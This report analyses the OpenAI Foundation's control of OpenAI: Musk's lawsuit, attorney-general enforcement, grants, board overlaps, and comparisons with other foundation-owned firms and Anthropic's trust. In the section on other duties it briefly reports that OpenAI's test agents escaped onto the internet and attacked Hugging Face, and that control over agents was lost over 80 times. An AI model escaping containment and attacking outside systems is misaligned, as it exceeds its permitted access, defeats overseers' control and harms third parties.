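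Musk first asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop the restructuring while the case went on, but she refused in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she thought it was a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, and saw evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit business himself. She indicated that she would be inclined to block the change if there was a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, doubted that there was a trust. She told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract had no more say over a nonprofit's conversion than a parent has over a grown child's career.

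The evidence was strong enough for a trial. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about it. Two months later Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose). In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue as a donor even though he had given through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that hands out money on the donor's advice.

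Two claims against OpenAI and its founders reached the jury in Oakland, one for breach of charitable trust and one for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Microsoft was accused only of helping with the breach. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed both claims as untimely.

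The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, or even whether Musk's money had created a trust. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also never reached Microsoft's role or OpenAI's argument that Musk should be barred from winning because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival AI business. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that the evidence of a breach was strong. He had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers had replied that the donations had no conditions attached, and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

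The dispute over whether Musk sued too late shows why gradual change is hard to litigate. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. On those facts, he had known enough for years to bring a claim. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the level of the profit cap, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Time limits protect defendants from stale accusations, but they suit a single betrayal better than a series of modest decisions. A donor who sues at the first small step may be told that nothing much has happened, but if he waits until the change is unmistakable, he may be told that he should have noticed earlier.

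Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal might be difficult, because when the time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

Even a win for Musk would have been an awkward precedent for charity enforcement. Few donors can pay for a three-week trial against one of the richest companies in the world, and Musk, who did, was running a competitor. Letting donors sue means more people watch a charity, but a donor may have his own reasons for wanting the charity's business to fail, whereas an Attorney General at least has no AI company to promote.

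Musk had also lost one of his arguments by the time of the trial. OpenAI (2026) reminded the court that he had once asked it to stop the restructuring if the two attorneys general did not approve, but both had since agreed not to object.

### The campaign for stricter enforcement

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, has no right to sue on the charity's behalf, so it has to persuade officials who have that right. Its members, and allies such as Public Citizen, have pressed Bonta and Jennings on several points.

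Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, had long argued that OpenAI was operating as an ordinary business, and Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. After the deal closed, the coalition wrote to Bonta again. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked for an independent valuation of the charity's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and for a review of whether the Foundation's board was independent enough.

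Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, so the price did get some independent review. But her announcement does not include Moelis's conclusions, and Bonta's memorandum relies on OpenAI's own assurance that the terms were fair. A published valuation would let outsiders check whether the terms were fair, though it would still depend on a guess about OpenAI's future profits.

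The coalition's objection to the safety terms is harder to answer. Aguilar and Bracy, two of its members, point out that the company's articles do not define the "safety and security" decisions in which only the mission counts. The memorandum gives a judge some guidance, because it describes the committee's field as safety practices in "model development and deployment". That wording seems to cover both how OpenAI trains a model and whether it releases one. But the committee's approval right depends on OpenAI's earlier practice, and only OpenAI and the officials who have questioned it know what that practice was.

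Critics also doubt that the committee has enough people to do its job. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the memorandum's first year by critics who have also lobbied Bonta, cites a warning by Not For Private Gain about relying on a handful of part-time directors. The memorandum obliges the company to supply whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, but leaves it to the Foundation to ask for them, so the Foundation could ask for little without anyone breaking the agreement. *OpenAI Report Card* therefore goes too far in saying that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Bonta's office has a similar problem, because the Foundation pays for his experts only when they review one of the changes that require 21 days' notice, and the state has to pay for all other monitoring.

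Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 looks like an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his point. The attorneys general replied in effect that they had strengthened that control. Jennings said the deal required "primacy for safety and security", and Bonta said it would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose. OpenAI, quoted in Transformer, called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. That may be true but not reassuring, since OpenAI has little competition on that measure.

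The Musk trial gave the campaign new information to use. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that a week after the verdict, the coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman and Brockman own shares, and to find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. Withholding them could have legal consequences, because Bonta promised not to object on the assumption that OpenAI had left out nothing material. But the coalition would need to show that there was already something to disclose at the time of the memorandum, because OpenAI signed the contract about two months later.

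In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed, in response to a public records request, that it was investigating OpenAI. They did not say what the investigation covered, but it may concern the charity's purpose, the security incidents that became public that summer, or both.

In its letter, the coalition asked the SEC to pause OpenAI's share sale, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses the risks of its structure. This could make documents public, which would help everyone trying to hold the Foundation to its purpose. But the SEC's job is to make sure buyers know what they are buying. If OpenAI told investors that its charity had little real independence, it might fully satisfy the securities laws.

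### Cases about other duties

Other officials are pursuing OpenAI under laws that apply to every business. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company. New York had demanded records on advertising, personal data and the treatment of children and old people. Florida's attorney general has sued under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents in October as part of a consumer protection inquiry.

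The largest of these cases is easy to confuse with charity enforcement because Bonta himself brought it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September as part of an ongoing investigation (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November, he sued both the Foundation and the company (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

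California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models without proper monitoring. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. He argues that AI developers must act safely "like any business". He could win without proving anything about OpenAI's charitable purpose, and a loss would not show that the Foundation's directors had met their duty to the mission.

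The memorandum entitled Bonta to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior managers and to timely information about its operations. He nevertheless had to use subpoenas, and he alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered them with little more than published material and redacted messages. If that is right, the regular meetings have not given him the information he most needed.

Bonta is asking the court to impose civil penalties on the Foundation, a charity whose assets he has a separate duty to protect. Any share the Foundation had to pay would reduce the money available for its mission.

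## What has the OpenAI Foundation done with its control and money so far?

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with OpenAI shares and share rights worth about $167 billion. It was then the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the account in the New York Times, which obtained the Foundation's tax filing.

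The English schools' sources of money, beneficiaries, decision-makers and wording all changed over generations. The Foundation has had its present form for thirteen months, so its record can at most suggest a direction.

### An endowment made of OpenAI shares

The endowment's share of income is a less useful measure for OpenAI than for a school, because the Foundation's endowment is a stake in the business. Unlike John Lyon's land, its shares would lose value if customers left. EconoTimes puts the company's revenue at about $50 billion a year as of November 2026, and the value of nearly everything the Foundation owns depends on investors' expectations for that revenue.

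The coalition EyesOnOpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify its assets in case AI valuations collapse, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Income was the earliest sign of drift at a school, but it can be little use as an early sign here, because the Foundation's wealth has depended on OpenAI's customers since it received its shares.

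### Small grants and a large denominator

The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of its year-end assets of $167 billion. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that US private foundations must normally pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. For assets of that size, 5 per cent would be about $8.4 billion.

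The 0.025 per cent figure makes the Foundation look less generous than it was. The Foundation received the shares on 28 October, so the figure compares a full year's grants with wealth it had held for nine weeks. It also could not quickly turn that wealth into cash, because the company was not listed on a stock market. The grants were large relative to the $14 million the Foundation had in January, and they were more than five times the $7.5 million that OpenAI gave in 2024. Even a private foundation has until the end of the following year to make its required payout.

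The Foundation's 2026 grants are a better test. In March, its chair, Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The Foundation has therefore met its target early if approvals count, but not yet if only payments count. The $1 billion is about 0.6 per cent of its assets at the end of 2025, roughly an eighth of what the 5 per cent rule would require.

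The Foundation's largest promise is $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. Taylor announced it on the day the restructuring closed. In January OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timetable. In June Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the Foundation's resilience programme, said only that the money would come "in the years ahead" in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

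At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfil. It would actually take longer, because some of the current spending goes to jobs and community groups, which are outside the two areas. But the Foundation has increased its grants very quickly and may well continue to. It has not published a schedule for the pledge, so there is no basis for saying it is behind.

### Who has received the money

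The Foundation announced most of its grants itself, including the grants to community groups described in *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026). Heath (2026) gives the sum for the Foundation's jobs programme in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation* describes the hepatitis C programme, and the Rockefeller Foundation announced a joint project with cities.

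| Announced | Amount | Recipients and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 US community organisations, to spend as they choose |
| First half of 2026 | $9.5 million | Health organisations and a journalism institute, for work with AI |
| April 2026 | Over $100 million | Six research institutions, for work on Alzheimer's disease |
| May 2026 | $250 million | A programme on jobs and the economic effects of AI |
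| June 2026 | Over $130 million | Organisations working on AI resilience |
| 2026 | $100 million | The Common Health Coalition, to get more people cured of hepatitis C |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 US nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism |
| October 2026 | $50 million, jointly with the Rockefeller Foundation | Cities, to improve public services with AI |

The Foundation was still finalising the Alzheimer's and resilience grants when it announced them. Those grants and the hepatitis C money total about $330 million, or 1.3 per cent of the $25 billion pledge.

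Harrow's beneficiaries were difficult to count, but they could at least be compared with the parish. The Foundation's mission covers all of humanity, and almost any useful grant benefits some people, so a better test is how much each grant has to do with AGI.

The Alzheimer's grants do fairly well on that test. Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer's*, argues that the disease suits AI because it has many interacting causes, which older methods have failed to untangle. The Arc Institute, one of the Foundation's partners, will expose laboratory-grown brain tissue to different combinations of risk factors and train AI models on the results. Another partner, the Institute for Protein Design, will use AI to design possible drugs for laboratory testing. The Foundation also wants to run trials of cheap existing treatments, such as a form of lithium, that companies have no commercial reason to test.

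The hepatitis C programme has a weaker connection to AGI. It aims to at least double cure rates in eight states within two years, mainly by getting treatment to people who aren't receiving it. This could save many lives, but it would be just as worthwhile if nobody were building AGI. Such grants are no sign of bad faith, but they show how easily a charity set up to influence a technology can end up using money from that technology to fund good causes in general.

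Grants for making AI models safe are closest to the original purpose. In June, the $130 million covered these grants as well as biosecurity, cybersecurity and research on young people, and the Foundation had not yet announced how much each area would get. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The Foundation now considers alignment only one part of what a good outcome requires. Zaremba told Heath that there is "no way to align fire" or electricity, and that society has to be resilient to the outcomes.

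It is reasonable to spend money preparing for risks that no single company controls, because a safe model from OpenAI would not save anyone's job or stop another company from releasing a dangerous one. But the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so besides helping other people cope with what the company builds, it can influence what gets built.

Critics also suspect that the grants serve the company's interests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes the coalition's Catherine Bracy calling the Foundation a "glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. The terms of the community grants are some evidence against this. Recipients may use any company's AI products or none. PICO California, a coalition member, received $450,000 with no limits on its advocacy beyond those the law sets for every charity, and said it would stay in the coalition.

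During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the coalition, for their internal communications about organising and funding. OpenAI was looking for links to Musk, but the nonprofits saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

The Foundation may also start doing business with the company it controls. In *Open roles*, the OpenAI Foundation advertises a job managing its partnership with OpenAI Group over access to models and computing power, and negotiating with other suppliers. If the Foundation paid OpenAI Group for that access, some of its charitable spending would return to the company as revenue. Free access would avoid that, but would make the Foundation's programmes more dependent on the company.

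### Who makes the decisions

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. In January 2026, all but one did. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. This gave the Foundation a second director who is not on the Group's board, as the agreement with California required, about six weeks before the deadline.

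*OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners in October 2026, concludes that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The campaigners wanted stricter terms from the start, and they think it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission before profit. Their point that the boards overlap is still strong, because anyone can check it by counting the directors. OpenAI generally answers that the company and the charity share a mission and succeed together. If that is always true, the overlap does no harm, but separate directors are there for cases where the interests of the two conflict.

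The campaigners also suggest that OpenAI appointed Christiano for public relations, since it was under heavy criticism over safety at the time. The timing fits, but he was a strange choice if OpenAI wanted reassuring publicity. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his warning that people could soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly. He said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

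Some people in Christiano's own field worry that OpenAI will change him more than he changes OpenAI. One commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to act with less integrity. This is one person's opinion, but the change it describes resembles what happened to governors who knew that their school depended on its boarders and stopped asking about the free places.

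Christiano can influence safety through more than his single vote on the full board. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But the committee's power to stop a release does not help with models still in testing, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

A case in which the Foundation overruled the business would be the clearest evidence that its control is real. Such cases may be hard to see from outside, since the Foundation's recent announcements are about grants, hiring and new directors rather than the committee's decisions. The committee might seldom refuse a release because it is weak, or because managers drop or change any plan they expect it to reject. Publishing what the committee asked the company to change, even months later, would help outsiders tell which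 explanation is right.

The Foundation's staff have close ties to the business too. Three of the five senior appointees Taylor announced in March had worked at OpenAI: an early employee, the former head of global impact, and Zaremba. The Foundation needs their knowledge of the technology and the company. Jacob Trefethen, who heads the disease programme, came from outside. He had overseen more than $500 million in grants at the funder Coefficient Giving.

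The report card's other serious charge is about directors' private interests. Evidence from the Musk trial showed Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that had dealings with OpenAI. Another director, Adam D'Angelo, owns shares in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which OpenAI lists as a partner. A congressional committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

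The shareholdings alone don't prove the self-dealing that the campaigners allege. A director can own part of a supplier whose contract is fair, and can stay out of the board's discussions of that contract. But the non-distribution constraint has the same gap here as it had at Harrow. To question one of these contracts, the Foundation would have to act through a board that includes the people with an interest in it.

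### A mission without the word "safely"

In its tax return for 2023, the charity described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, filed after the restructuring, it changed the mission to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The OpenAI Foundation still uses the second wording.

OpenAI maintains that nothing fundamental has changed. On the day the restructuring closed, Taylor wrote that OpenAI was still a nonprofit dedicated to its founding mission of 2015. That is too simple, because the purpose it first registered in California was research to advance "digital intelligence". But OpenAI had used something close to the present wording in public since its 2018 Charter, so the new tax return partly brought its filing into line with its public statements. The mission line on a tax return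 also only describes the charity's objects and does not amend them, and the agreements of October 2025 gave safety decisions a protection that the old mission line did not.

The other deleted phrase may be more useful for understanding drift than "safely", which critics have concentrated on. In 2019 OpenAI took on investors who expected a return, and for years afterwards it still described its mission as unconstrained by any need to generate one. Harrow also changed its wording long after it had changed its practice.

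*OpenAI Report Card* connects the missing word with the closure of four safety teams. Its full account spreads the closures over roughly two years, so some came before the restructuring, though its summary gives the impression that all four came after. Staff from a closed team may also continue its work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI has since disclosed further safety incidents and asked California's governor for stricter rules, including independent audits. The campaigners reply that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

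The most recent closure matters most for judging the Foundation, because when the company disbanded its Preparedness team in 2026, the Foundation's safety committee already had a right to information about the company's safety work and could call on its staff. If the committee examined the decision and agreed to it, the Foundation was using its control, wisely or not. If the committee learned of it only afterwards, the company made an important safety decision without the Foundation.

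## What happened to other charities and trusts that controlled businesses?

When the Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen died in 1887, his brewery, Carlsberg, went to a foundation he had created to support science. The foundation still controls the company. Cases like this are closer to OpenAI than the English schools are, because the charity and the business are separate bodies. Some of them have gone much better than we would expect from Harrow's history.

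### Danish companies owned by foundations

Economists call a body like Jacobsen's an industrial foundation. The founder permanently gives it a controlling stake in a company, and it has no owners or members. Its board often picks its own successors and follows a charter, which usually requires it to look after the company and give spare dividends to good causes. Such foundations are common in northern Europe and control a large part of the Danish stock market.

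*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed slightly better than those with private owners or scattered shareholders. Standard economic theory, though, predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets richer if the company prospers and the foundation has most of its money in one firm. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies also changed owners and managers less often and borrowed less. Campaigners for this kind of ownership like to quote a survival figure from the Danish research: about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, against about 10 per cent of others.

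The survival figure probably makes foundation ownership look better than it is. Founders seldom leave a company to a foundation until it has succeeded, so the comparison is partly between established firms and all the start-ups that failed young. Researchers who start from a current list of foundation-owned firms will also miss any company that went bankrupt or that its foundation sold.

These studies also measure whether the company does well, not whether the foundation keeps to its purpose. Harrow, for example, would score very well on survival because it is more than 450 years old and has never changed hands. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* comes a little closer, describing a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms scored about 8 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings.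 But these ratings apply the same standards to every company, so they can't show whether a particular foundation is doing what its founder asked.

### Novo Nordisk: control that survived a listing

The drug maker Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can keep control of a listed company for decades. Its predecessor, Novo, listed in Copenhagen in 1974. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds all the company's A shares through a holding company, and the foundation's charter forbids it to sell them. Investors trade the B shares, each of which has a tenth as many votes.

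The A shares make up about 24 per cent of the total, and each has ten times the votes of a B share, so together they carry (10 × 24)/(10 × 24 + 76), or about 76 per cent, of the votes. The foundation also owns some B shares, which bring its holding to about 28 per cent of the company's value and 77 per cent of its votes. The company could issue many more B shares before the foundation lost its voting majority.

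In October 2025 the foundation used those votes. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to the American company Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted to replace directors faster than the company's board would accept. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over as chair of the company's board the following month. By contrast, when OpenAI's nonprofit tried to overrule the business in 2023, it failed within five days.

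But the Danish foundation was pressing for better commercial results, which shareholders and many employees would also have wanted. Its charter allowed this, because one of its purposes is to provide a stable base for the companies, alongside making grants for science and humanitarian work. The case is good evidence that special voting shares work, but not that a foundation can use them to make a company give up profit.

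Danish foundation-owned companies also tend to earn more where the foundation is more separate from their management, for instance by having its own board. A foundation whose directors do not run the company can judge the company's managers more objectively.

### Hershey: who decides whether a charity may sell?

In 1909 the American chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created a trust to run a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. He later gave the trust control of his company. The school now takes disadvantaged boys and girls of any race.

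By the early 1960s the trust was receiving more than the school spent. In 1963 the county court that supervises the trust used cy-près to release $50 million for a new medical centre that Pennsylvania State University would run in the town of Hershey. The surplus existed partly because the trustees had not built a bigger school, though there were still poor children it could have taught. The hospital must nevertheless have done a great deal of good. In 1999 the same court refused to let the trust spend surplus income on an institute for research and teacher training.

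The trust's next big proposal would have helped the school's finances. Education Week (2002) reported that in July 2002 the trust said it was exploring a sale of its controlling interest to diversify. It held about a third of the company's equity and three-quarters of the votes. The trustees had a strong case, because the children depended on the price of one company's shares and a buyer would pay extra for control.

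Former pupils, townspeople and Pennsylvania's Attorney General, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, objected to the sale. The Herald-Standard's *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale* reports that Fisher was drafting a law to let trustees consider a community's interests, not only the charity's proceeds, before selling such a stake. A judge granted him a temporary injunction. The trustees gave up the sale even though the chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion.

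The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale and fell back to $65.00 when the trustees abandoned it. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Sitkoff and Klick (2008) use the share price to estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust owned about a third of the shares, so on that estimate it lost some $900 million that it could have spent on poor children.

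Fisher was using his power over charities mainly to protect a town, though as Attorney General he was supposed to represent the trust's beneficiaries, who were the children. He could argue that Hershey had built the town too and would have hated to see the factory go. California's Attorney General similarly counted OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the gains from its restructuring.

The judge also criticized the trustees. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reports that he called them "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve" and wanted the board reconstituted. He ordered the trust to give the Attorney General prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control, similar to the 21 days' notice that OpenAI's Foundation must now give California. Fortune (2016) reported that the company still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's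 investments that year.

### Health charities that exchanged control for money

OpenAI's abandoned plan to exchange its nonprofit's control for charitable funds followed a route that many American health charities had already taken.

Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer. In the early 1990s it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and in 1993 it sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public. State regulators did not at first make the parent give anything to charity, because it was still a nonprofit and held the rest of the shares. Consumer groups and legislators objected that the charity had become little more than a holding company for a business. After a long dispute the parent agreed to give its whole value to charity, and in 1996 two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received roughly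 $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares.

The state did much better than it would have under the original arrangement. For comparison, the conversion of another Californian health plan, Health Net, had endowed the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in 1992. The Blue Cross foundations also had to sell their WellPoint shares over time, so their income stopped depending on the insurer. They make grants to improve Californians' health and have no say in what WellPoint's successor charges or whom it insures.

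That loss matters less for an insurer than it would for OpenAI. Californians could buy health insurance from other companies, and a foundation can pay for clinics without controlling an insurer.

Charities with stakes in hospitals have made similar exchanges. In 2011 the Colorado Health Foundation sold its stake in a group of Denver hospitals to its partner, the for-profit chain HCA, for $1.45 billion. The foundation had been both a grant-maker and a part-owner of a hospital business, and after the sale it was only a grant-maker.

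Patients do not always suffer when a hospital becomes for-profit. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that had converted with 631 similar ones that had not. Profit margins improved more at the converted hospitals, but the study found no difference in death rates or in the proportion of poor patients. For-profit owners may behave better than their critics expect, or the nonprofit hospitals may already have been behaving like businesses, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the drift came before the conversion, as it did before Harrow's new statutes of 1874.

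### Mozilla: full ownership, one big customer

The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, has kept full control of the businesses it owns. According to Mozilla (2025), they are meant to serve the foundation's vision of the internet and earn money for it. The largest makes the Firefox web browser and has no outside shareholders for the foundation to please.

Mozilla does have customers, though, and Google matters far more than the others. Search engines pay to be the default in Firefox. In 2023, these deals brought in about $495 million, roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's income (OMG! Ubuntu, 2024). Mozilla's expenses that year were about $496 million.

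In resource dependence theory, a funder's power over an organisation depends partly on whether the organisation could find the money elsewhere. Mozilla could in 2014, when it replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine for American users. It went back to Google in 2017. Firefox has since lost much of its share of the browser market, so Mozilla has less to offer a rival bidder.

A recent court case showed this dependence. After a judge found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, the US government asked him to ban payments of this kind. Mozilla, whose mission is an open internet that no single company dominates, opposed the ban. Its finance chief testified in 2025 that losing the money could put Firefox out of business. The judge let Google keep paying, but not for exclusive deals.

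A cynic will say that Google had bought an ally. Mozilla's respectable answer was that Firefox is one of the few browsers not built on Google's own software and that killing it would make the web less open, and it may well have been right. But an organisation that needs the money will find such an answer easier to believe, and nobody can know what Mozilla would have argued if Google had been paying it nothing.

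The charity itself receives little of the search money. Mozilla reports that in 2023 the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from its companies, less than 4 per cent of the search payments, and $7.8 million in donations and grants. Most of the remaining search money went on making and promoting the products. This split is weaker evidence of drift than it would be at a school, because a free, independent browser is arguably the best thing Mozilla does for the public.

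### Loans to the poor

Researchers can compare whom many organisations serve by studying microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many of these lenders began as charities and later sought commercial investors. Critics feared they would move to richer customers, because one loan of $1,000 costs much less to run than ten of $100.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, tested for mission drift among several hundred microfinance lenders over eleven years. Their main measure was average loan size, on the reasoning that poorer people borrow less. They also looked at whether lenders shifted towards lending in towns, to men, and to individuals rather than groups.

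They found no increase in average loan size across the industry, and no general move towards towns or individual lending. But lenders tended to make larger loans when their profit per customer rose, and also when their costs rose. Lenders may therefore leave the poorest behind because they are seeking higher profits or because they are inefficient. Rising costs had likewise squeezed out free places at the endowed schools.

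Loan size is an imperfect measure of drift because it rises when a lender drops its poorest customers, but also when those customers do well and borrow more. The sample also includes only lenders that had obtained an outside rating, usually to attract funders, so it leaves out many that were too small or too weak to seek one. Still, the result and the weak link that Suykens and colleagues found between commercial income and serving easier clients suggest that earning money from customers does not by itself produce drift on a large scale.

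### Anthropic's trust: votes without money

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI Group. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no economic rights. The trust can therefore appoint four of the seven directors, and gains nothing if the company's shares go up.

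| Body | Share of the company's value | Power over its board |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | about 28% | about 77% of votes |
| Hershey trust, 2002 | about a third | about three-quarters of votes |
| Mozilla Foundation | all | all |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | 26% | appoints every director |
| Anthropic's trust | none | elects four of seven directors |

OpenAI's Foundation both chooses the directors and relies on its shares for money, while Anthropic has split those roles between its trustees and a separate fund. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic gave its own Public Benefit Fund about 5 per cent of its shares, in a class that normally has no votes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, says the fund will give to charities and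 perhaps to people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who have lost their jobs. The trustees have less reason to want fast growth, but they also have no wealth of their own to hire experts or go to court.

Anthropic set up the trust as a "purpose trust", which pursues an aim rather than benefiting particular people. It is not a charity, so an attorney general's authority over charitable property does not obviously extend to it. Lawyers who helped to design it wrote in 2023 that its terms could be enforced by the company and by shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust exists for the public's long-term benefit, but the public has nobody to act for it as the two attorneys general can in OpenAI's case.

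Its powers are also narrower than its majority suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a new model too dangerous to release, they could advise against it or replace directors, but they could not stop the release themselves, as OpenAI's safety committee can. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that the prospectus does not make clear who would make the final decision on such a release.

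Shareholders can also change or override the trust. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company said that a large enough supermajority of them could alter it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a review of the company's certificate of incorporation just before the listing, found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of shareholders. Any power to bypass the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

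Anthropic filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing in June 2026 and a public version in October. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The trust kept its four board seats, but the listing created a new share for the company's seven founders that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

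The founders' share protects Anthropic from outside investors but also gives the founders considerable power over the trust. Mowshowitz, who earlier criticised OpenAI's restructuring, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Employees vote through a separate class of share that counts only on certain matters. The founders' share lapses after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. For now, the trustees can resist shareholders who want more profit much more easily than they can resist the founders.

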